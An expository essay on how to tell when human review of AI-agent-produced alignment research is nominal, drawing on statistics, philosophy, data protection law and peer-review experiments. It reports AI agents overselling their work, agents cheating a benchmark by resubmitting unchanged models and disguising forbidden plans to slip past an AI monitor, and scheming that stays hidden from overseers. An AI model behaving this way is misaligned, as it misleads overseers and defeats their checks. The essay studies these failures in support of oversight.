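# Detecting nominal review of research conclusions that cannot be checked quickly

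## Research conclusions that cannot be checked quickly

Nominal review, or rubber-stamping, is review in which the reviewer would have approved the work whatever the evidence was. The reviewer opens the document, perhaps leaves a comment, and signs. In software, failing tests and crashes tend to expose this eventually. Research on AI systems has fewer such failures, and alignment and interpretability research in particular produce conclusions that a reviewer may be unable to check quickly.

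Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and to find out whether a given system does. Their work includes engineering, such as devising a training method that makes a model lie less, and measurement, such as building a test in which a model gains something by lying and counting how often it lies. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, contains billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a programmer, so even its developers cannot read off what it computes. Interpretability researchers record the network's internal activity (its "activations") while it processes text, and try to explain in words what parts of that activity represent.

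AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, now do a good deal of this work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an early division of labour in which agents optimise training methods against alignment measures, generate test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour. People set the targets and combine the results into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely a system is to be safe. Even tasks that look mechanical involve many small decisions. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present what it found, and these choices shape the result before a person sees it.

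The person's job is then largely to approve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, describes people as setting research priorities, choosing which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to deploy a system. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to figures OpenAI published in November and reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. The time available for work that needs approval could be higher, because a lot of agent time goes to chores that don't need it, or lower, because researchers don't spend the whole day reviewing.

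The reviewer also cannot simply trust the agent's own account of its work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports from experience that AI systems often oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

### Ground truth and when it arrives

Ground truth is a fact or outcome that someone can use to judge whether a conclusion is right or wrong. It must be independent, meaning that it comes from neither the conclusion's author nor the reviewer's opinion of the conclusion. For a weather forecast, the ground truth is the weather that follows.

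Errors in research are sometimes found very quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. Any competent reader can check whether a sign in a derivation is correct.

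Checking a research conclusion can take decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Whether the aether existed had a correct answer all along, but that did not help a referee in 1870. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show how unreliable scientific judgement can be.

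Review therefore depends heavily on when the ground truth becomes available, as well as on whether it exists. Missing ground truth also distorts what people know about the agents. When OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded at researchers' tasks between January and July 2026, it counted only tasks for which its classifier could find a ground truth outcome and dropped the uncertain ones. This is a sensible way to count, but it means that the rising success rates describe the work that is easiest to grade.

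### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, which helps to sort research work by how well it can be evaluated. As Bowkis and colleagues describe it, tasks lie on a spectrum between the two. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria and verifiable results, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Bowkis and colleagues include deciding what a research paper implies among their examples of fuzzy tasks.

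*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on measuring AI capabilities, distinguishes two reasons a task can be fuzzy. The goal itself may be unclear, or the goal may be clear enough but it is hard to check whether anyone has met it. The post also points out that benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule) undersample fuzzy tasks because they are difficult to grade.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to review. Nobody can write down exact rules for what counts as a bus in a photograph, yet people recognise buses without trouble. The worrying category in Bowkis and colleagues' paper is the *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy task, where human judgement about the output is systematically flawed. A second and third reviewer would catch most random slips, but adding reviewers who share a blind spot does very little.

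Alignment has many of these tasks because it lacks the direct feedback available in research that aims to make models more capable. In that research, a team trains a model, runs it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent signal in alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a harmful action that its developers did not intend, but researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage. They instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and trials on weaker models. Running a proxy can be a crisp task, but deciding what its result implies about the model is a fuzzy one. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated alignment research to be hidden from reviewers at this step.

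### Alignment work that a benchmark can mark

Some alignment research produces results that can be checked quickly, and automation has gone well there. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes "automated alignment researchers" built at Anthropic, which are agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. The agents worked to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

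For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper, which the system froze so that the agent could not revise it to fit the results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and handed it to a separate evaluator. The agent knew the names of the three to five benchmarks it was trying to improve on but never saw their test questions, and it did not know that there was one more benchmark.

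The scoring was simple. For each benchmark *b*, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 each method closed, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, multiplying the *n* fractions together and taking the *n*th root, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

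The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the maximum of many noisy scores tends to be inflated.

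The agents produced 1,601 methods, "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". If a supervisor had approved every one unread, little would have gone wrong, because a useless method would still have received a poor score. Some agents tried to cheat, and a second round of AI monitoring confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

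Human approval mattered little in this set-up because the scores came from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues limit their results to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and write that the results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also describe the benchmarks as proxies for how models misbehave once released. The study therefore had ground truth for whether a method improves the score on a hidden deception test, but not for whether it makes models honest, which is the kind of conclusion a developer would want approved.

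### Three conclusions without quick marking

Three invented conclusions show what a reviewer faces when no such evaluator is available. The reviewer can check parts of each conclusion today.

**"This feature detects deception."** A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something. Suppose an AI agent finds the passages on which one feature was most active, notices that most of them involve somebody lying, and writes this description. The description is correct if the feature is active when the model itself deceives and inactive otherwise, and if the rest of the network uses it as a signal of deception. But other descriptions could fit the same passages. The feature might respond to stories about con artists, to accusations, or to little more than the word "lie". Nobody designed the network's parts to a specification, so the answer can't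 be looked up. Even labelling the test cases is difficult, because a false statement counts as deception only if the model "knew" it was false, and establishing that is itself a research problem.

Researchers can get partial evidence within hours by scoring the description on how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. A full answer might have to wait years for a better understanding of the network, and may never come. A reviewer can immediately confirm that the passages are in the dataset, the averages are right, the code read the intended part of the network, and the cited papers exist and contain the findings the agent attributes to them. Even if all of these checks pass, the feature could still be about con artists.

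**"The drop in this honesty score shows the model became less honest."** Suppose the score fell from 82 to 74 after a round of training. In an afternoon, a reviewer can recompute both averages, confirm that the questions and grading were the same each time, and check whether eight points is more than the score varies between repeated runs. These checks don't establish that the model became less honest, because the score could have fallen for other reasons. The training may have damaged the model's memory for facts, so that it now makes false statements it believes are true. The model may have begun to guess where it used to decline to answer. Or the format of its answers may have changed, so that the grading program misreads them.

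The ground truth here is whether the model now asserts things it takes to be false more often than before, both in ordinary use and in the test. Researchers can test some of the rival explanations in days or weeks by regrading a sample of answers by hand or asking the same factual questions without any incentive to lie. But whether the model lies more often might become clear only after long use, if at all, and by then the developer will probably have retrained it.

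**"This training method makes scheming unlikely."** Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The ground truth is what the trained system does when it has a real opportunity to cause harm, which its developers cannot safely arrange as a test. An incident after deployment could reveal it. It could also remain unknown, because a system that schemes competently looks the same as one that does not scheme for as long as its scheming stays hidden.

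The word "unlikely" also makes a conclusion harder to check. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of scheming at 2% and another at 30%, and everybody then learns for certain that the model is not scheming. The first researcher had given that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.70, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Even perfect knowledge of one model would hardly settle who had judged the method better.

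A reviewer can still immediately check the training code, the number of runs, the test scores and their margins of error, the citations, and whether the tested model is the one the conclusion is about. These checks can reveal serious mistakes, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a model that did not scheme in the tests is unlikely to scheme elsewhere, which the checks do not settle.

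## What makes a review nominal

When a reviewer approves one of these conclusions, whether the developer should trust it more depends on what the reviewer would have done with a bad conclusion.

A conclusion is *sound* if its evidence supports it and *unsound* if not. The conclusion "This feature detects deception" could be true but unsound if the agent relied on passages that fit three other descriptions equally well. A sound conclusion can also be false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Reviewers mostly have to judge soundness rather than truth, since the evidence is what they have.

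### When an approval is evidence

An approval is evidence of soundness only if the reviewer approves sound conclusions more often than unsound ones:

P(approve | sound) > P(approve | unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". The gap between the two probabilities is the reviewer's *discrimination*. If the gap is zero, the approval was equally likely either way, so hearing about it should not change anyone's opinion.

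Suppose two reviewers assess the same 1,000 conclusions, of which 800 are sound. Reviewer A approves 95% of the sound conclusions and 30% of the unsound ones. Reviewer B approves 82% of each kind.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions approved (of 800) | 760 | 656 |
| Unsound conclusions approved (of 200) | 60 | 164 |
| Total approved | 820 | 820 |
| Share of approved conclusions that are sound | about 93% | 80% |

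Working in odds gives the same answer. Before review, the odds that a conclusion is sound are 4 to 1. A's approval multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, raising them to nearly 13 to 1. B's approval multiplies them by 1, so they stay at 4 to 1.

An auditor who sees only that each reviewer approved 82% of the work cannot tell A from B. A reviewer who approved all 200 unsound conclusions and only 620 of the 800 sound ones would have the same approval rate. About 76% of the work that reviewer approved would be sound, compared with 80% if there were no review.

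Even a 100% approval rate proves little over a short run of reviews. The reviewer has not separated sound conclusions from unsound ones, but there may have been no unsound ones to reject. If 80% of conclusions are sound, there is about an 11% chance that ten in a row are all sound, and then approving all ten is correct. In practice, nobody knows what share of conclusions are sound. The auditor also can't calculate A's two approval rates without knowing which conclusions were sound.

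### Nominal review and ineffective review

A review is *nominal* when its verdict does not depend on the evidence and reasoning in the work, once we hold presentation and source fixed. Presentation covers things like layout, length and fluency. Source means the person, team or AI system that produced the work. Write *a*(*e*, *p*, *s*) for the chance that the reviewer approves a work with evidence and reasoning *e*, presentation *p* and source *s*. The review is nominal if

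*a*(*e*, *p*, *s*) = *a*(*e′*, *p*, *s*)

for any two bodies of evidence *e* and *e′* that the reviewer might have received. *Content sensitivity* is how far the verdict moves when the evidence or the conclusion changes and the presentation does not. It comes in degrees, so a review can be almost nominal.

Without the clause about presentation and source, the definition would miss too many nominal reviewers. A reviewer who sends back anything with a messy chart does reject some work, and some of that work is probably bad, but the reviewer might not have read any of the numbers in it.

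It isn't always obvious whether a change affects the presentation or the evidence. A workable rule is that a change is presentational if it leaves the support for the conclusion as it was. Recolouring a chart is presentational by this rule, but removing its error bars is not, because they show how much the result varies.

*Ineffective* review is a different failure, in which the reviewer engages with the evidence but cannot tell sound conclusions from unsound ones. In the honesty score example, suppose twenty reports conclude that a model became less honest, all based on drops larger than the variation between runs, but in ten of them the grading program misread a new answer format. The reviewer studies the scores and approves only reports with drops of more than six points. If misread answers produce drops that large as often as real dishonesty does, the reviewer approves sound and unsound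 reports at the same rate, even though the verdicts depend on the scores.

A reviewer who never opens the evidence may need more time or a reason to care, but the reviewer with the six-point rule has already spent the time and needs to know about answer formats.

### What a test can reach without ground truth

Without an answer key, an organisation can directly test only whether a reviewer's verdict responds to the evidence. A verdict that ignores the evidence cannot distinguish sound work from unsound work that is presented similarly and comes from a similar source, and even one that responds to the evidence may fail to do so. If these claims are right, an organisation can show that a review is nominal but cannot certify that a real review reached the right answer.

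The claim about ignoring the evidence is close to arithmetic. Take all the works that share one presentation and one source, and suppose the reviewer approves each with a probability of 82%, whatever its evidence. Then the reviewer approves 82% of the sound ones and 82% of the unsound ones, and discrimination within the group is zero. (A reviewer might look better than this on a handful of works by luck.)

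The same reasoning limits discrimination for reviewers who respond only a little to the work. The approval rates for sound and unsound works are both averages, so they cannot differ by more than the gap between the reviewer's highest and lowest chances of approving a work. If a reviewer's chance of approving is always between 80% and 85%, discrimination is at most five percentage points. At best, that reviewer's approval raises a conclusion's chance of being sound from 80% to 81%.

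The claim also requires that the works compared reach conclusions the reviewer finds equally plausible. Otherwise, she can discriminate between them by their conclusions alone. For example, a reviewer who has worked on deception for years might reject "this feature detects deception" without opening the data, because nearly every such conclusion she has met was unsound. Her review is still nominal, since nothing in the data could have changed her verdict. This matters for swap tests, which exchange a conclusion or explanation for one that belongs to other evidence, because a reviewer can reject an absurd replacement without having looked at the evidence.

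The honesty-score reviewer shows that a responsive verdict can fail to discriminate. This should be common in the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, though how often it happens is an empirical question.

The claim about testing is the most open to challenge. An investigator can measure content sensitivity without knowing whether the original conclusion was right, by changing the evidence, keeping the presentation, and seeing whether the verdict changes. But an investigator who attaches a conclusion to data from an unrelated experiment knows that the result is unsound. That knowledge is a small piece of ground truth, so the investigator can also measure discrimination on works built for the purpose. These works leave out mistakes that nobody has recognised, because nobody knows how to build them in, so the claim still holds for ordinary research output.

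### Trying the definition on hard cases

Suppose an interpretability researcher looks at the top passages in a report on a supposed deception feature for ten seconds and correctly approves it. Her review is real, despite its speed, because she would have refused if the passages had all contained the word "lie". Being correct doesn't make a review real, since a reviewer who approves everything is right 80% of the time when 80% of conclusions are sound. An outsider also couldn't identify a nominal review by timing it, because a colleague could take the same ten seconds and approve the report without looking at it.

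Another reviewer spends three hours on a report, recomputes the averages, reads the code, and approves an unsound conclusion. One miss doesn't make the review ineffective, let alone nominal. Reviewer A misses 30% of unsound conclusions and is still worth having. Misses become a problem when they are systematic. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly for radiologists at every level of experience. They had the images in front of them, so a failure to look doesn't fully explain the errors. The drop in accuracy was measurable because the study had correct answers to compare with.

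Approving reports on the author's record is harder to classify, because it can work very well. Suppose a careful team produces 400 reports, of which 380 are sound, and a careless team produces 200, of which 100 are sound. Overall, 80% are sound, as before. Without opening any reports, a reviewer approves everything from the careful team and nothing from the careless one. This reviewer approves 79% of the sound reports and 17% of the unsound ones, so discrimination is about 62 percentage points, nearly as good as reviewer A's 65. Of the approved reports, 95% are sound, a higher share than reviewer A achieves.

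But the review is nominal. Anybody who knew that a report came from the careful team already gave it a 95% chance of being sound, so the signature added no information. If one AI system produced all the reports, the reviewer could not use their source to tell sound reports from unsound ones. EDPS similarly considers a process in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system made it.

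Police in Durham used a risk tool from 2017, and officers frequently followed its recommendations. That alone is weak evidence that their review was nominal, because officers who checked every case would also have agreed with a good tool most of the time.

A review is also nominal if the reviewer responds only to how fluent the writing is. He can seem strict, because he may reject a third of submissions, write long comments and ask for revisions. If careful researchers also tend to write well, his verdicts may even track quality slightly. But among equally well-written submissions, his verdicts don't separate good work from bad. Language models can write fluently about both good and bad evidence, so he can infer little from fluency about the quality of work they write up.

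Finally, a reviewer may read closely and understand the problem but have no power to refuse. The EDPS reports that when Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives a milder example. A manager gets an automated alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it names the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system.

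The manager's opinion depends on the evidence, so it would be unfair to say that the manager rubber-stamped anything. But the official outcome doesn't depend on the evidence. We apply the definition to the outcome because other people rely on it, so the review is nominal.

### Severe tests and tracking the truth

Philosophers of science use a similar definition. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have found a flaw if there were one. Data that agree with a claim therefore give it little support when the method was almost certain to produce agreement.

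If we treat review as the test and approval as a pass, an unsound conclusion would fail reviewer A's test 70% of the time, which is useful but hardly severe, and reviewer B's 18% of the time. But a high failure rate alone is not enough. A reviewer who rejects 99% of conclusions at random would fail nearly every unsound one, yet their approval would be no evidence that a conclusion is sound. Mayo also requires that the result fit the claim, and a random approval fits a sound conclusion no better than an unsound one.

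Her account improves on the simple definition in one respect, because it defines severity relative to a particular kind of error. A reviewer who recomputes the averages in the honesty report has tested severely for arithmetic mistakes but hasn't tested at all for a misread answer format. The same signed review can therefore be real for the arithmetic and nominal for the interpretation.

However, Mayo would object to part of the argument about reviewer A. The figure of 93% describes a batch of conclusions, and she denies that a batch's success rate measures how well the evidence supports any one conclusion in it. In the case of the reviewer who trusts the careful team, a Bayesian, who expresses belief as probability and updates it on evidence, can accept 95% as the right degree of confidence in a report from that team, but Mayo would say that nobody has tested the report.

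Robert Nozick's account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) applies to a single case. It holds that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth, meaning that they would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Philosophers call the first condition *sensitivity*. A review meets this condition if the reviewer would have rejected the conclusion had it been unsound.

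Asking whether a reviewer would have approved a report if its conclusion had been unsound is too loose a test, because a reviewer who approves everything can pass it. Suppose a scrupulous author withholds any report whose evidence looks weak. If the conclusion had been unsound, the reviewer would not have approved the report, but only because the author would never have submitted it. Nozick faced a similar problem with a grandmother who can see that her grandson is well, but whose family would have told her he was well if he had been ill. She would have believed it either way, yet she does know, because she is looking at him. Nozick solved the problem by holding fixed the method by which a person forms a belief. Holding the presentation and source of a submitted report fixed solves it for review.

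Nozick's sensitivity is more demanding than content sensitivity. It requires the verdict to change when the conclusion is wrong, whereas content sensitivity requires only that the verdict change when the content does. A reviewer who meets Nozick's condition by relying on the evidence is not nominal, but many reviewers who fail to meet it are not nominal either. No reviewer could meet it if the logs were forged with perfect consistency, because the forged report would look exactly like an honest one.

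Some philosophers prefer a condition called *safety*, which Ernest Sosa defended in 1999. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Safety is the wrong condition for detecting nominal review, though it may be the better account of knowledge. If the careful team is careful enough, a reviewer's signature on its report could not easily have been wrong, even if the reviewer never read the report.

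### What data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan or a benefit. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm", so European regulators have had to define token review. This law does not govern research review, but the regulators faced the same problem of distinguishing reviewers who make a decision from those who only sign it off.

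The main EU text is *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the group, endorsed the guidelines, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated. The Working Party wants the overseer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

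The phrase about actual influence comes close to the definition of nominal review, but it concerns the human's effect on the decision rather than the evidence's effect on the human. A reviewer who overturned every fifth decision at random would have plenty of influence, so the requirement to consider the data has to exclude them.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. Having a human at the bank involved does not automatically change that. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in October 2026.

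The UK has put the idea into statute. Since February 2026, a decision there is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for the human. They should:

- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
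- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects people to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks do not suffice, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. The text is not final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft ICO assessment (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

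One of the guidance's examples shows where the standard is loose. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It may well be, but we can't tell from the example whether the manager would have withheld the warning if the data had been different, for instance if the clock had been wrong.

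According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO earlier took a more pointed position, warning that decisions may effectively count as solely automated where reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because reviewer A and reviewer B could both routinely agree with a system that is usually right.

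### Effort and results

Regulators mix two definitions of a real review. An effort-based definition requires the reviewer to do enough, usually by spending time, reading the material and keeping a record, while a result-based definition requires the review to improve the decisions. The EDPS leans towards results, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and not a formality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft focuses more on the conditions under which the assessor works. The authority writes that the less time an assessor has, the less meaningful the intervention, but that no ideal amount of time exists because it depends on the context.

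The hard cases come out differently under each definition:

| Reviewer | Enough effort? | Better results? | Outcome depends on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances and is reliably right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads for hours and systematically misses the flaw | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves on the author's record | No | Yes, if authors differ in quality | No |
| Responds only to fluency | Perhaps | Only if good writing goes with good evidence | No |
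| Reads closely but cannot refuse | Yes | No | No |

The best argument for judging a review by effort is that a manager can require effort in advance and check it afterwards in a single case, without waiting to learn whether the conclusion was right. Judging by effort is also fairer to reviewers, who control how carefully they read but not whether the evidence misleads them. And some effort is necessary, because a reviewer who has seen only a summary can't respond to a fault in the data. This is one reason the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, wants overseers to have access to all the information relevant to a decision.

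One argument for judging reviews by their results is that reviewers exist only to improve decisions. Another is that effort is easy to fake, because if an organisation counts minutes, people will leave documents open for longer. But measuring results requires ground truth, and usually many decisions as well.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) combines both approaches. It includes workload limits and realistic timeframes, and suggests tracking the error detection rate and the override rate. The error detection rate is a good measure if somebody knows where the errors are. The override rate is a much weaker one, since it is the same for reviewers A and B, who both turn down 18% of the work.

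Dependence on the evidence is harder to observe than effort, because it concerns what the reviewer would have done with different evidence. It is easier to assess than results, because an investigator can change the evidence and see whether the reviewer's decision changes. But it is a weak requirement. The reviewer with the six-point rule meets it, and so would someone who read only the last table and rejected any report with a negative number in it.

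## Why later failures and planted errors say little

An organisation that suspects its reviewers of signing without reading usually either waits and counts how much of the approved work turns out to be defective, or plants an error in a document and sees whether anyone objects. Both tests can work well for software, but they are limited for a conclusion about whether a model is honest, because no ground truth is available to check it against.

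### Counting failures after approval

The escape rate is the share of approved work that people later find defective. If a team approves 1,000 code changes and 30 of them break something within a month, the escape rate is 3%. This rate is informative for code because faulty code usually fails soon and in ordinary use, so the failures that surface are a reasonable sample of the faults.

Now suppose reviewers have approved 1,000 interpretive conclusions about AI models. After 18 months, later work has settled 20 of them, and all 20 were right. Dividing zero failures by 1,000 approvals gives an escape rate of 0%, but 980 of those approvals have had no chance to fail. The right denominator is 20. If the true error rate is *p*, and the settled cases are independent and random, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^20. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to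 5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A spotless record is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 14%, or roughly 140 bad approvals.

This would still be useful with a fair sample. About 7% of reviewer A's approvals were unsound, compared with 20% of reviewer B's. If every unsound conclusion were also false, 20 clean results in a row would happen about 22% of the time with A's approvals and 1% of the time with B's, so the record would favour A by about 19 to 1.

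The 20 settled cases are very unlikely to be a fair sample of the 1,000 approvals, because the conclusions settled within 18 months are probably the easiest to settle. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are easy and 2% of those are wrong, while 20% of the other 900 are wrong. The approvals then include 182 errors. If all 20 settled cases come from the easy group, there is still a 67% chance that none of them is wrong. Without any assumption about which cases get settled, the record is consistent with any error rate from 0% to 98%.

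The bias could also run the other way, since people look harder at work that matters to them. *Peer review*, a chapter by Martyn (2011), is an imaginary conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. The editor admits that journals publish flawed papers and rely on readers to write in about them. His journal has about 100,000 subscribers. The 1,601 training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced have no such readership, and an interpretive mistake in a report that nobody builds on could go unnoticed indefinitely.

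Even a complete escape rate would partly reflect how careful the authors were, since a reviewer who approves everything from a careful team will have a low rate. To calculate discrimination, or how well a reviewer separates sound work from flawed work, an auditor would also need to know what became of the rejected work, which organisations rarely track.

Alignment poses a worse problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually corrects bad judgement by iteration, in which researchers build on a mistaken idea, see it fail, and revise it. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it may deploy the model before anyone finds the mistake, so the failure that would correct the reviewer's record is the same failure the review was supposed to prevent.

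### Planted errors in medical journals

A tester who can't wait for real errors to surface can plant some. The results show how well a reviewer handles real work only if experts agree that the planted flaw is a flaw, it resembles the flaws in real submissions, and reviewers who catch it also tend to catch real ones.

Medical journals ran the classic experiments. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reviews changed this. Martyn adds that a few reviewers found four or five of the errors and "quite a lot didn't detect any".

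A larger trial at the same journal, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), gave similar results. The researchers asked 607 reviewers to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference.

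*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript if they had been trained and 109 minutes if they had not. Rubber-stamping would not take that long, so most of them probably engaged with the papers and still missed two thirds of the major errors. Missing a flaw of this difficulty is therefore weak evidence that a review is nominal.

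Some of the planted errors that reviewers didn't report may not have been missed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* test paper with eight planted errors. She told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. An error count would have given her at most three out of eight, even though her verdict was correct. Schroter and colleagues' results also show why the verdict matters, since over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject them.

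### Planting a flaw in an interpretation

Most of these errors concerned how a trial was run or analysed, and textbooks describe how to do both. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt et al., 1998) came closer to testing how well reviewers judge a conclusion. Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of propranolol for migraine, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript, and received 203 reviews from an emergency medicine journal's reviewers. Of these reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

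Baxt and colleagues could mark that answer because they had deliberately made up results and conclusions that did not fit together. This is harder with a conclusion such as "this feature detects deception". Suppose an agent's report originally said that the feature "is active on many passages about deception", and a tester changes this to "detects deception". Some specialists might call this an overclaim and others normal shorthand in the field. If the reviewer lets it through, the tester has no agreed basis for marking the reviewer wrong.

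The tester could choose a cruder flaw, such as a feature that is active mostly on recipes. Everyone would agree that this feature doesn't detect deception, but an agent is unlikely to submit such a report, and a reviewer who catches this flaw may still miss the one involving con artists. More obvious planted flaws are easier to agree on but less like the mistakes that worry people.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) deal with this by leaving interpretation out of their benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, published in November. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and had an AI agent insert 357 errors. The errors affected mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and had three grades of severity. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, while a blatant numerical error could be a set of percentages that adds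 up to more than 100. They then ran twelve AI reviewing systems on the altered papers and on clean copies, to measure false alarms as well as detected errors.

Each of these errors is objective and has a definite location in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues exclude novelty, significance, adequacy of experiments, missing controls and interpretive judgement because these are much harder to quantify and generally lack a clear ground truth. They also set aside any objection that was open to interpretation before counting false alarms on the clean copies. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they remove most of what a reviewer of the report on the deception feature has to judge. The main fault in that report would be a missing control, since nobody checked what else the feature responds to.

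Even within these limits, the types of error planted may not match those that occur naturally, as Zubeldia and colleagues say of their own study. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, raises a similar complaint about a different study, which planted errors in clinical trials. Li says that spotting those errors has little in common with ordinary paper review in the life sciences.

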